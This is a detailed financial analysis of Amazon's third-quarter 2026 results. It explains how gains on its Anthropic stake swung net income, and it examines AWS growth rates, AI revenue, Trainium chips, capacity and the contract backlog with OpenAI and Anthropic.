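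If Amazon exceeds its latest guidance range by a similar amount, its operating income will be about $35 billion. On sales of $247 billion, that would be a record margin of 14.2%. If AWS's margin is 38.6%, the retail segments would need a margin of about 8%, compared with 7.0% in the fourth quarter of 2025. That may not require much underlying improvement, because most of the special charges in that quarter probably fell on retail and reduced its margin by about a percentage point.

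## Why net income fell while operating income rose

Amazon's operating income rose by $10.7 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but its net income fell by $0.5 billion. Net income fell mainly because the 2025 figure included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and the 2026 figure included nothing comparable. Without the 2025 gains, net income would have risen by almost half.

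### How a stake produces income without cash

Amazon reports investment gains under "other income (expense), net", which together with interest makes up non-operating income. The gains therefore affect net income and earnings per share but not the operating margin.

Amazon has invested in Anthropic through both convertible notes and preferred stock, and it accounts for them differently. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending in March. It estimates the notes' market value every quarter and records changes in that estimate in "other comprehensive income", a separate statement for gains and losses that accounting rules exclude from net income.

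Amazon keeps its nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic on the books at the last recorded value until there is evidence of a new price, such as a funding round, or of a lasting loss. Suppose Amazon records its shares at $10 each and Anthropic then sells similar shares to other investors at $25. Amazon raises the value of its own shares to $25 and reports the $15 difference as other income, although it has sold no shares and received no cash. New prices appear only occasionally, so the gains are infrequent and large.

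Exchanging notes for stock also adds to net income, because the gain that had built up outside net income moves into it. Amazon exchanged some of its notes in the first quarter of 2026 and recorded a $4.5 billion gain. Judging by the change in the balance sheet, the new stock was worth about $4.9 billion, so the notes had originally cost about $0.4 billion. Amazon also raised the value of its preferred stock by $12.3 billion that quarter because of new prices. Together, these amounts make up the $16.8 billion of Anthropic gains that Amazon reported for the quarter.

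### The size of the swings

These gains can change net income substantially from one quarter to the next. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported non-operating income of $53.4 billion, primarily from Anthropic. That was almost twice its operating income, and it helped bring net income to $62.6 billion. In the third quarter, net income fell by two-thirds, while operating income rose by 2%.

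| | Operating income | Anthropic gains in net income, before tax | Net income | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $17.4 billion | $9.5 billion | $21.2 billion | $1.95 |
| Q4 2025 | $25.0 billion | Probably small | $21.2 billion | $1.95 |
| Q1 2026 | $23.9 billion | $16.8 billion | $30.3 billion | $2.78 |
| Q2 2026 | $27.5 billion | Most of $53.4 billion | $62.6 billion | $5.75 |
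| Q3 2026 | $28.1 billion | Probably little or none | $20.7 billion | $1.89 |

The entry for the fourth quarter of 2025 is inferred from Amazon's cash flow statements, which show $10.8 billion of non-cash investment gains and similar items for the second half of 2025. The third quarter's Anthropic gains account for $9.5 billion of that.

The $53.4 billion was only about half of Amazon's investment gains in the second quarter. Amazon recorded another $55.7 billion before tax, or $42.0 billion after tax, in other comprehensive income, where it reports changes in the value of the notes it holds. Together, the gains were about four times the quarter's operating income.

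Almost none of the non-operating income was cash, so Amazon subtracted $53.4 billion of it from net income when calculating operating cash flow. Amazon also recorded $18.2 billion of income tax for the quarter, but $17.7 billion of that was deferred, meaning it was not due yet.

Investment losses can outweigh operating profit in the same way. In 2022 Amazon had a net loss despite positive operating income, because its stake in the electric vehicle maker Rivian lost much of its value.

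### Non-operating income in the third quarter of 2026

The summary in Amazon's results announcement did not state third-quarter non-operating income, but it can be estimated from other figures. 凤凰网's *亚马逊2026年Q3财报* (2026) gives operating income of $28.076 billion and net income of $20.685 billion. Amazon's tax rate in the first half of 2026 was 23% overall, and about 21% on income other than investment gains. At those rates, its third-quarter pre-tax income would be $26.1 billion to $26.9 billion, so Amazon probably had a non-operating loss of $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. It would have broken even on non-operating items only if its tax rate was above 26%.

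A loss of this size would not be unusual. In the first quarter, Amazon lost $1.3 billion on listed shares and warrants (rights to buy other companies' stock), although the Anthropic gains hid that loss.

The nine-month accounts also suggest that Amazon recorded little or no gain on Anthropic in the third quarter. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments from January to September. Other income was $69.1 billion in the first six months alone, which can account for all of those gains.

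The estimate also helps explain why earnings per share missed the consensus although operating income beat it. At the same tax rates, analysts' forecasts of $26.2 billion in operating income and $1.96 per share imply that they expected a non-operating gain of $1 billion to $1.7 billion. A loss instead of that gain would have reduced earnings by about 20 cents per share. The higher operating income added back about 13 cents, leaving the 7-cent miss.

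### The comparison without the 2025 gain

Amazon reported the $9.5 billion in Anthropic gains before tax, so removing them from 2025 net income requires an assumption about the tax rate. The rate is probably about 25%, because Amazon set aside between 24.6% and 25.5% for tax on its main gains on notes in 2025 and 2026. At 25%, the Anthropic gains added $7.1 billion to net income in the third quarter of 2025, or about 66 cents per share.

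| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $17.4 billion | $28.1 billion | +61% |
| Net income, as reported | $21.2 billion | $20.7 billion | −2% |
| Net income without the Anthropic gain | $14.1 billion | $20.7 billion | +47% |
| Net income without the gain or the special charges | $17.3 billion | $20.7 billion | +20% |
| Earnings per share, as reported | $1.95 | $1.89 | −3% |
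| Earnings per share without the Anthropic gain | $1.29 | $1.89 | +46% |

The tax rate matters little here. At 21%, the American federal rate, net income without the gain would have grown 51% instead of 47%.

However, 47% overstates the improvement, because the 2025 quarter also included $4.3 billion of charges for a legal settlement and severance. Excluding those charges too, again at a 25% tax rate, reduces the growth to 20%, or closer to 15% if Amazon could not deduct any of the settlement from its taxable income. Both rates are below the 29% growth in operating income without the charges, probably because of the non-operating loss in 2026.

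Without the gain and the charges, earnings in the 2025 quarter would have been about $1.59 per share, almost exactly the $1.58 analysts had forecast.

### What Amazon owns

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. Besides the $8.0 billion of notes, it bought $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

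Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, puts Amazon's holding at 1.94 billion nonvoting shares, or 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at that price. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, uses the figures in slightly earlier documents, 1.92 billion shares and 14.7%.

Amazon also still holds some of its notes. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on the year Amazon bought them. At the lower price, each dollar lent converts into stock worth almost $40 at the listing price. Converting all the remaining notes would raise Amazon's holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, and add $128 billion to the value of its stock. But the terms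 allow conversion only while Amazon owns 12% or less, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the listing.

Amazon may invest more in Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to provide up to $20 billion in exchange for notes or, after a listing, common stock. The money becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the arrangement ends 30 months after the listing, in May 2029. Amazon also got an option to invest up to $5 billion in later funding rounds, and any amount it invests that way reduces the $20 billion. It had bought $5 billion of preferred stock in April, so the second-quarter total of $10 billion suggests that it used the whole option.

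Its stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is newer. Amazon bought $15.0 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026 and committed to buying $35.0 billion more. It can buy those shares at any time, but must buy the remainder if OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, subject to some conditions. Any commitment still unfulfilled on December 31, 2028 expires. Amazon may already have invested some of the $35.0 billion, since it spent $24.4 billion on acquisitions and unlisted investments in the second quarter, and only $10 billion of that went to Anthropic.

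Amazon accounts for its OpenAI stock the same way as its Anthropic preferred stock, so a new OpenAI price would also create a gain or loss in net income. Amazon had recorded no sizable gain on OpenAI by the end of March, when its stakes in private companies stood at $48.1 billion, including $32.0 billion of Anthropic preferred stock and OpenAI shares that had originally cost $15.0 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, Amazon would have to pay the original price for the rest of its commitment. It would get a bargain if OpenAI's value has risen and overpay if it has fallen.

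### What the Anthropic listing could do to the fourth quarter

Anthropic's listing could raise Amazon's fourth-quarter net income by around $50 billion. This is an inference from the filings, not a company forecast. Amazon has said it will keep its stake, but it can report a gain without selling.

Amazon values listed shares at their market price each quarter and reports the change in their value under other income. Its Anthropic shares are an unlisted class, but they convert into ordinary listed shares when Amazon sells them, so Amazon will presumably value them at or near the market price on December 31.

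The gain depends on how much of that value Amazon has already recorded. Amazon carried the preferred stock at $32.0 billion in March and bought $10 billion more in the second quarter. Its gains on private investments since March come to about $51 billion, if the nine-month figure of $62.9 billion and the first-quarter figure of $12.3 billion measure the same thing. That would put the stock's recorded value at no more than about $93 billion at the end of September, compared with $161 billion at the listing price. After allowing for the cost of any notes that Amazon converted for the listing, the pre-tax gain would be roughly $65 billion.

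At a 25% tax rate, that would add about $49 billion to net income, or $4.50 per share. The midpoint of Amazon's operating income guidance, $31 billion, would add about $24 billion after tax. Net income could therefore be around $73 billion, compared with $21.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Liverance calculates that every $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes Amazon's pre-tax income by about $1.9 billion. A $10 fall would reduce net income by about $15 billion, more than half of what the entire business is likely to earn after tax in the quarter. The stake would produce a loss only if the shares ended the year below about $50.

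Amazon's remaining notes could have an even larger effect, but probably not in the fourth quarter. Their gains stay out of net income as long as Amazon holds them as notes. If Amazon waives the 12% limit and converts them while Anthropic's shares are still near $83, a gain of more than $100 billion could enter net income at once. Amazon would have considerable control over which quarter that happens in.

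### Which profit figure describes the business

Net income is a poor measure of how well Amazon's stores and data centers are doing because it combines operating income, which comes from the business, with non-operating income, which comes mainly from investments. It also leaves out gains on the Anthropic notes that Amazon has not yet converted into stock, so it does not fully measure the investments either.

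The distinction matters when valuing Amazon by its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. Amazon's shares closed at $243.79 on October 29, before the results, according to 凤凰网. Earnings over the previous four quarters were $12.37 per share, which gives a ratio of about 20. Excluding the investment gains of the first half of 2026, earnings were about $7.50 per share and the ratio was 32. Also subtracting the value of the Anthropic stake, about $15 per Amazon share, from the share price lowers the ratio only to about 30.

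Operating income also has a weakness because it excludes interest. Amazon's interest expense rose from $0.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.3 billion a year later as it borrowed more. That is still small compared with operating income of $27.5 billion, but it is a recurring cost of running the business, unlike a change in the price of Anthropic's shares.

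## AWS growth of 39.3% and the $184 billion run rate

AWS's sales were $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% from a year earlier. Year-over-year growth has sped up for six quarters in a row (Chen, *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, 2026) and was last this fast in the fourth quarter of 2021 (ServerNews, *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты*, 2026). But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 12.3% in the second quarter to 8.9% in the third. AI services seem to supply up to about half of AWS's growth, and ordinary cloud computing supplies the rest.

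Exchange rates hardly affect these figures. In each of the five quarters through March 2026, AWS's growth rounded to the same percentage whether or not currency changes were included.

### What the run rate measures

AWS's $184 billion run rate is its quarterly revenue of $45.98 billion multiplied by four, so it adds no information to the quarterly figure.

AWS's actual sales over the twelve months to September 30 were about $161 billion, 12% less than the $184 billion run rate. To reach $184 billion for 2026, AWS would need fourth-quarter sales of $58 billion, over 25% more than in the third quarter.

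A run rate isn't a forecast either, because it leaves out any future change in sales. If AWS kept growing 8.9% a quarter, its sales over the twelve months from October 2026 would be about $229 billion. AWS is growing so fast that the $184 billion run rate is more than it sold in the past year and probably less than it will sell in the next.

### Year-over-year and sequential growth

The table shows both growth rates since the start of 2025. The last column compares each quarter's average daily sales with the previous quarter's.

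| | AWS sales | Year-over-year growth | Sequential growth | Sales added since previous quarter | Sequential growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $29.3 billion | 16.9% | 1.7% | $0.5 billion | 3.9% |
| Q2 2025 | $30.9 billion | 17.5% | 5.5% | $1.6 billion | 4.3% |
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20.2% | 6.9% | $2.1 billion | 5.7% |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 23.6% | 7.8% | $2.6 billion | 7.8% |
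| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28.4% | 5.6% | $2.0 billion | 8.0% |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | 36.7% | 12.3% | $4.6 billion | 11.0% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | 8.9% | $3.8 billion | 7.8% |

Year-over-year growth is the combined effect of the last four sequential rates. For the third quarter of 2026 the calculation is:

**1.078 × 1.056 × 1.123 × 1.089 ≈ 1.39**

Each new quarter replaces the same quarter of the previous year in this product. In the third quarter of 2026, growth of 8.9% replaced growth of 6.9%, so the year-over-year rate rose even though quarterly growth had slowed from 12.3% in the second quarter. The 12.3% will stay in the product until the spring of 2027.

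AWS grew 8.9% from the second quarter to the third. Four quarters at that rate would compound to about 41%, slightly more than the 39.3% year-over-year growth that Amazon reported. Growth was clearly slower than in the second quarter, when the quarterly rate would have compounded to 59% over a year.

The third quarter had 92 days, one more than the second, which slightly inflates its sales because AWS charges for much of its capacity by the hour or second. Sales per day rose 7.8% from the second quarter, which compounds to about 35% a year. Adjusting for the number of days also removes the apparent dip in the first quarter of 2026, which had only 90. Growth in daily sales rose steadily until the second quarter of 2026, then fell back to roughly its rate of the previous winter.

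One slower quarter after an exceptional one is weak evidence of a slowdown. Sales can jump when a large data center opens, so some of the growth expected in the third quarter may have come in the second. Over the two most recent quarters, AWS grew 22%, compared with 14% over the previous two.

The next few year-over-year rates will need careful reading for the same reason. To keep year-over-year growth at 39.3%, AWS must grow 7.8% quarter over quarter in the fourth quarter, 5.6% in the first quarter of 2027 and 12.3% in the second. If it grew a constant 8.9% each quarter, the year-over-year rate would be 41%, then 45%, then 41% again. Reporters would probably describe this as an acceleration followed by a slump, even though quarterly growth had not changed.

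### AI and core revenue

Amazon divides AWS's business into AI and "core", its name for everything else, including ordinary computing, storage and databases. AI customers pay for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which uses it. Inference makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). That is good for AWS if it lasts, because inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the product.

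In the second-quarter call, transcribed in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Jassy compares AI demand to a barbell. At one end, AI laboratories and a few very popular applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, use enormous amounts of computing. At the other, companies use AI to save money on tasks like customer service and fraud detection. In the middle are the programs companies already run their businesses on, most of which use little inference. Jassy expects the middle to become the largest part of demand, but doesn't know whether it will grow as steeply as the laboratories have.

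Jassy told analysts that core computing and core storage revenue each grew in the third quarter at their fastest rates in years, according to 鲍's translation in 华尔街见闻, but he gave no figures. Figures from the previous two quarters allow a rough split between AI and core revenue. AWS's AI run rate was over $15 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and Amazon put it at over $25 billion in the second. If both were close to those round numbers and Amazon calculated them from quarterly sales, AI revenue rose from about $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion. AI would then have contributed $2.5 billion of the $4.6 billion that AWS added, or slightly more than half, and core revenue would have grown about 6% from the first quarter to the second.

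The year-over-year split between AI and core services is less certain. Amazon said that AI revenue was growing by "triple-digit percentages", so it had at least doubled from the second quarter of 2025, when it was at most $3.1 billion and could have been much less. AI therefore contributed between 28% and 55% of the year's growth, and core services grew by between 16% and 30%. AI was only about 15% of AWS's sales, and even at the low end core services contributed almost half of the growth, which is hard to reconcile with the common view of AWS as a slow old business with a fast AI business attached.

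An AI run rate for the third quarter would show whether growth slowed in AI or in core revenue. AWS's quarterly sales rose by $3.8 billion from the previous quarter. If the AI run rate rose by another $10 billion, core revenue grew only 3.6%, which would mean that AWS depended increasingly on AI. If it rose by $5 billion, core revenue grew 7%, which would mean that demand for AI had cooled after an unusually strong spring.

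Faster AI growth has not obviously made AWS less profitable. Its operating margin fell from 39.4% in the second quarter to 38.6% in the third, but Olsavsky told analysts in July that the second quarter had included a gain of about $600 million on electricity contracts, mostly at AWS. Amazon had revalued the contracts, as accounting rules require, and received no cash. Without the gain, AWS's second-quarter margin was about 38%. Unless the third quarter had a similar gain, AWS's underlying margin rose slightly, which weakens the case that memory prices or depreciation had begun to reduce it. Jassy's description of AI margins as "rapidly improving" implies that they are still below those of core services.

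### Bedrock

Bedrock is an AWS service that lets customers use AI models from many companies. A customer's program sends a request that names a model, and AWS runs that model on its own machines and returns the answer. Customers can switch from one company's model to another's without moving their data or setting up new security controls. AWS doesn't pass their requests to the model's developer or use them to train the underlying models. A customer that adapts a model to its own needs gets a private copy.

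During the third quarter, Amazon added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI unit and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Jassy expects that six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, and that most customers will use several of them. If one model became much better than the rest, customers would have less reason to pay for a choice of models, and its developer would have more power over the price AWS pays. Amazon is also building a leading model of its own, partly to control costs.

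The number of tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold in a year. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock grew nearly sevenfold.

Amazon gave no starting figure for either multiple, so we can't use them to work out how much money Bedrock makes. If these companies had been spending $50 million a quarter, sevenfold growth would have added $300 million, about 2% of the $13 billion by which AWS's quarterly sales rose over the year. If they had been spending $500 million, it would have added $3 billion, or 23%.

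Dividing one multiple by the other doesn't show that the price of a token fell by more than half, because the 17-fold growth covers all customers and the sevenfold growth covers only the largest American companies. Token prices also differ greatly between models, so a shift toward cheaper models would raise the number of tokens much faster than revenue, even if AWS never changed a price.

Amazon's earlier announcements contain slightly better evidence about total spending. Amazon reported that customers spent 170% more on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and more in the second quarter than in all previous quarters combined. For every dollar they spent in the fourth quarter of 2025, they therefore spent $2.70 in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $3.70 in the second. These figures still don't reveal total spending in dollars, but they cover all customers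 and show that much of the growth is recent.

On the third-quarter call, Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, which suggests annual revenue of at least $2 billion. Bedrock is only part of AWS's AI business, which also rents chips directly to AI laboratories and had a total run rate of just over $25 billion in the second quarter. Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2 is probably a large part of AWS's core business, which had a run rate of around $144 billion in the second quarter, so Bedrock would have to grow several times over to match it.

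### Trainium and Graviton

Amazon designs two main kinds of chip for its data centers. Trainium is an AI accelerator, a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. AWS uses it for both training and inference, and Jassy said in April that most of Bedrock's inference ran on it. Graviton is a central processor, or CPU, which handles the varied step-by-step work of ordinary software. Of the 1,000 customers that use EC2 most, 98% use Graviton.

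Amazon argues that both chips offer better price-performance, meaning more work per dollar. Jassy told analysts that Trainium2's price-performance was about 30% better than that of comparable graphics processors (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, and that Trainium3 was another 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. The two gains can't be combined to compare Trainium3 with current GPUs, because newer GPUs have improved too. For Graviton, Amazon claims up to 30% to 40% better price-performance than the alternatives. These are all Amazon's own comparisons, and a customer's results depend on the software it runs.

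Jassy said Amazon's chips saved customers over $2 billion in the third quarter. The chips business had an annual run rate of over $25 billion in the second quarter, or about $6.3 billion a quarter. If the same work cost 30% to 40% more on other chips, customers would save between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion. Amazon probably calculated its figure in a similar way, so the figure adds little to the price-performance claim.

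The chips' run rate overlaps with AI revenue. A customer who rents Trainium to run a model probably contributes to both, so adding the two $25 billion figures together would count some revenue twice. The chips figure also includes Graviton, which mostly serves core computing, and Nitro, a family of chips that handle networking and security inside AWS's servers.

Demand for Trainium chips appears strong. In April, Trainium2 was largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly sold out, and customers had reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from general release. Short-term capacity on an earlier generation of Trainium cost more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, although old computing equipment normally gets cheaper. The increase shows how scarce AI capacity is, and it means some of AWS's growth may come from higher prices rather than more computing.

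#### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Until now, customers have had to use Trainium through AWS. In July, Jassy said there was "a real chance" that Amazon would sell the chips for use in other companies' data centers. By October, Amazon planned to start doing so in late 2027. Chen's headline links the decision to capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

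Whether selling Trainium chips to outside customers would add to Amazon's profits depends on whether AWS is shorter of chips or of power and buildings. If chips are scarce, each one Amazon sells is one it can't rent out, and renting may earn more over the chip's life. If power and buildings are scarce, Amazon could sell chips it has no room for, and the buyers would supply the power. Power was the biggest constraint in mid-2025, according to VectorShift, and that shortage favors selling.

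Selling chips would also bring in revenue sooner, because AWS earns rent from a chip over several years but a seller records the whole price at once. In April, Jassy estimated that the chips business's run rate, then just over $20 billion, would be $50 billion if the business sold that year's chips to AWS and other buyers. Outside sales from late 2027 could therefore raise Amazon's growth rate without a matching increase in the use of its chips. But they would not bring customers' data and other programs into AWS, which Jassy considers the main benefit of its AI business.

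### Whether AI use brings in core business

Jassy calls this benefit a flywheel, in which each step strengthens the next. AWS's features and security attract customers, who move their programs and data there and want to run inference close to that data. Running AI also uses AWS's core services, and the extra revenue pays for more features.

There are sound technical reasons for AI to increase the use of core services. When an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, searches a database or runs code, most of that work happens on CPUs. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and improves from the results, also runs on CPUs. AI also produces data that customers have to store. Meta's agreement to use tens of millions of Graviton cores, the separate processing units within a CPU, is the clearest example, because Amazon says Meta wants them for its AI agents.

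Meta is an AI developer, though, and its needs are a poor guide to those of an airline or a bank. Core revenue could also be growing for other reasons. Jassy estimates that 85% of global IT spending still goes to companies' own data centers, and says AI tools have made it easier to move even old mainframe systems to the cloud. New AWS data centers may also have relieved shortages that held back core sales. In either case, AI and core revenue would rise together even if using AI did not lead customers to buy more core services.

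Olsavsky reported in July that customers' core spending increases as they invest in AI. This is relevant, but early adopters of AI are probably also the fastest-growing companies in general. A better test would compare customers who started using Bedrock with similar customers who did not, and check whether the two groups' core spending had grown at the same rate beforehand. Core revenue excluding the AI laboratories would also be useful, since a few very large buyers could account for much of the acceleration.

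Separate quarterly figures for AI and core revenue would be useful, but they would not fully show how much of AWS's growth comes from AI, because Amazon classifies revenue by product. When an AI agent runs on a rented Graviton processor, the rental counts as core revenue, even though AI is the reason for it. If Jassy is right about the flywheel, AI is responsible for more of AWS's growth than the AI revenue figures show. Core services would then also offer less protection against a fall in AI demand, because part of their revenue would depend on that demand.

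### How fast AWS is adding capacity

Customers had reserved AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027 before the results, Bishop reported. AWS's growth therefore depends largely on how quickly it can install equipment. Jassy told analysts that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reported.

One chip every 14 seconds is about 6,200 a day, 570,000 a quarter or 2.25 million a year. In April, Amazon said it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months, over half of them Trainium, or about one every 15 seconds. Landing a chip may not be quite the same as installing it, but the comparison suggests that the number of chips added per year grew by less than a tenth, while AWS's spending and sales rose much faster. Newer chips do more work and cost more, so a chip count is a poor measure of capacity. Jassy's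 figure also doesn't show how many old chips AWS retired.

Electrical power is a better guide, since it limits how much equipment a data center can run. On a call in October 2025, Jassy said that AWS had twice as much power capacity as in 2022 and would double it again by 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). VectorShift's summary of that call says AWS added 3.8 gigawatts over the preceding twelve months. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon planned to add at least one more gigawatt in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

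In July 2026, Jassy said AWS was still on course to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. That requires capacity to grow 36% to 41% a year, depending on whether the count starts in October 2025 or at the end of that year. AWS's sales grew 39.3%, about as fast as its planned power capacity. For sales to grow much faster than that for long, AWS would have to earn more from each megawatt, by using more efficient chips or charging higher prices.

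## AWS's signed contracts and its forecast of growth above 40%

At the end of September 2026, customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of services that Amazon had not yet delivered, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for about 40% of that total. Amazon expects AWS's sales to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The contracts make that forecast more credible, but they probably cover well under half of the sales it requires. The rest depends on new business and how fast Amazon can add capacity.

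### What backlog measures

Backlog is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Suppose a customer agrees in October to buy $10 billion of computing over five years, starting in January. AWS's backlog rises by $10 billion immediately, but its revenue doesn't change until January. If the customer then uses $500 million of computing each quarter, AWS records that amount as revenue and its backlog falls by the same amount. AWS may receive the cash before or after it provides the service.

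Orders are the new contracts that customers sign during a period. They are related to backlog as follows:

**Closing backlog = opening backlog + new contracts − revenue earned from existing contracts**

AWS's backlog rose by $82 billion in the third quarter. It stood at $496 billion at the end of June, according to *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026). New contracts must have been worth more than $82 billion, because AWS was also fulfilling old ones.

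AWS accounts for most of the $578 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). Amazon counts only contracts with an original term of more than a year, so the figure excludes customers who pay each month for what they use.

### What the backlog supports each year

At the end of March, Amazon's long-term contracts had an average of 5.5 years left, according to the investor Tunguz, who cites the company's quarterly filing. Anthropic's ten-year contract, signed in April, has probably raised the average to about six years. Dividing $578 billion by six gives about $96 billion a year, or a little over half of AWS's $184 billion run rate.

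That division assumes that AWS earns the money evenly, which is wrong in two ways. Contracts differ in length, and AWS earns the money from short ones sooner. For example, two contracts worth $100 each, one lasting two years and the other ten, have an average length of six years. Dividing their total value by six gives $33 a year, but they bring in $60 a year for the first two years and $10 a year after that. This effect makes the $96 billion estimate too low for the next year or two.

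The second error works in the other direction. Many of AWS's largest contracts are for data centers still under construction, which customers can't use yet, so their spending starts low and rises. The two errors partly cancel out, but nobody outside Amazon can tell which is larger.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic commitments

OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of AWS services over seven years. In February 2026 the companies expanded the agreement by $100 billion over eight years.

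In April, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. Its IPO filing gives a minimum of $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

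| Date | Backlog | Increase since previous date | Large contracts signed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | About $200 billion | – | – |
| March 31, 2026 | $364 billion | $164 billion | OpenAI, $38 billion and $100 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | Several, which Amazon listed without values |

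The starting figure of $200 billion (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025) excluded some deals that Amazon had made in October 2025 but not yet announced.

Spread evenly, OpenAI's commitments are worth about $18 billion a year and Anthropic's about $11 billion. The combined $29 billion is about 16% of AWS's run rate. The two companies make up a much larger share of the backlog because their contracts are unusually long.

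Anthropic may well spend far more than its minimum. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, AWS added 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity and its run rate rose by about $22 billion, or nearly $6 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would bring in nearly $30 billion a year instead of $11 billion. The comparison is crude, since new capacity takes time to fill and AI chips bring in different revenue from ordinary servers, but it suggests that Anthropic would pay well above the minimum if it used all the capacity it has secured.

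### Whether the backlog is diversified

Jassy described the backlog to analysts as diversified, according to the translation of the call that 鲍 published. Commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, or 43% of the $578 billion backlog. Both companies have already used some of what they ordered, and if they have spent evenly, about $230 billion remains, or 40% of the backlog. OpenAI also signed another AWS agreement between the two most recent earnings reports. Amazon did not disclose its value, so the true share could be higher.

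The backlog is hard to call diversified when OpenAI and Anthropic make up 40% of it, though Amazon has a case if the word means that AWS is also signing many other customers. Without those two companies' $248 billion, the backlog would be $330 billion, 65% more than the entire backlog a year earlier. With them, it grew 189%, so the "triple-digit" growth that Amazon reported depends on their contracts.

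The two companies also face many of the same risks. AWS may rent the same chips to the winner if one loses customers to the other, but both will struggle at once if businesses decide that AI models are not worth what they cost. The backlog would be safer if one of the two were in a different industry, such as banking, even if each company's share stayed the same.

### What 40% growth requires

AWS's sales for the first three quarters of 2026 were $125.8 billion. If growth in the fourth quarter is close to the third quarter's, sales for the year will be about $176 billion. Growth of exactly 40% would then give these figures:

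| Year | AWS sales | Growth | Sales added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $176 billion | 36% | $47 billion |
| 2027 | $246 billion | 40% | $70 billion |
| 2028 | $344 billion | 40% | $98 billion |

AWS could go from 36% to 40% growth without speeding up its quarterly growth, which was 8.9% in the third quarter of 2026. It would need to grow just under 9% each quarter until the end of 2028. This would be difficult because the same percentage becomes a larger amount of money as sales grow. AWS added $3.8 billion to its quarterly sales in the third quarter of 2026, and by the end of 2028 it would have to add about $8 billion every quarter.

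AWS's existing contracts can't supply all of its forecast sales. Those sales total $590 billion for 2027 and 2028, slightly more than the whole contract backlog, and some of the backlog won't become revenue until the 2030s. If the backlog became revenue at $96 billion a year, it would cover about 39% of forecast sales in 2027 and 28% in 2028.

AWS has always sold a great deal outside long contracts, which makes this less alarming. Its backlog in September 2025 was about $200 billion, spread over several years, yet it sold $161 billion of services in the following twelve months. Existing customers will also renew contracts and sign new ones before 2028.

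OpenAI's and Anthropic's minimum spending commitments account for only a small part of the forecast growth. To meet the forecast, AWS's annual sales have to rise by $168 billion between 2026 and 2028. The two companies' minimums total $29 billion a year, which would be only 17% of that increase even if neither had paid anything in 2026. So either the two will spend well above their minimums, or AWS needs very large growth from other customers.

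### Whether AWS can build fast enough

Jassy is confident largely because demand exceeds AWS's capacity. He told analysts in July that even the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend in 2026 would not provide enough capacity to meet that year's demand. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* that Jassy also expected a shortage in 2027 and called existing demand for 2028 "striking".

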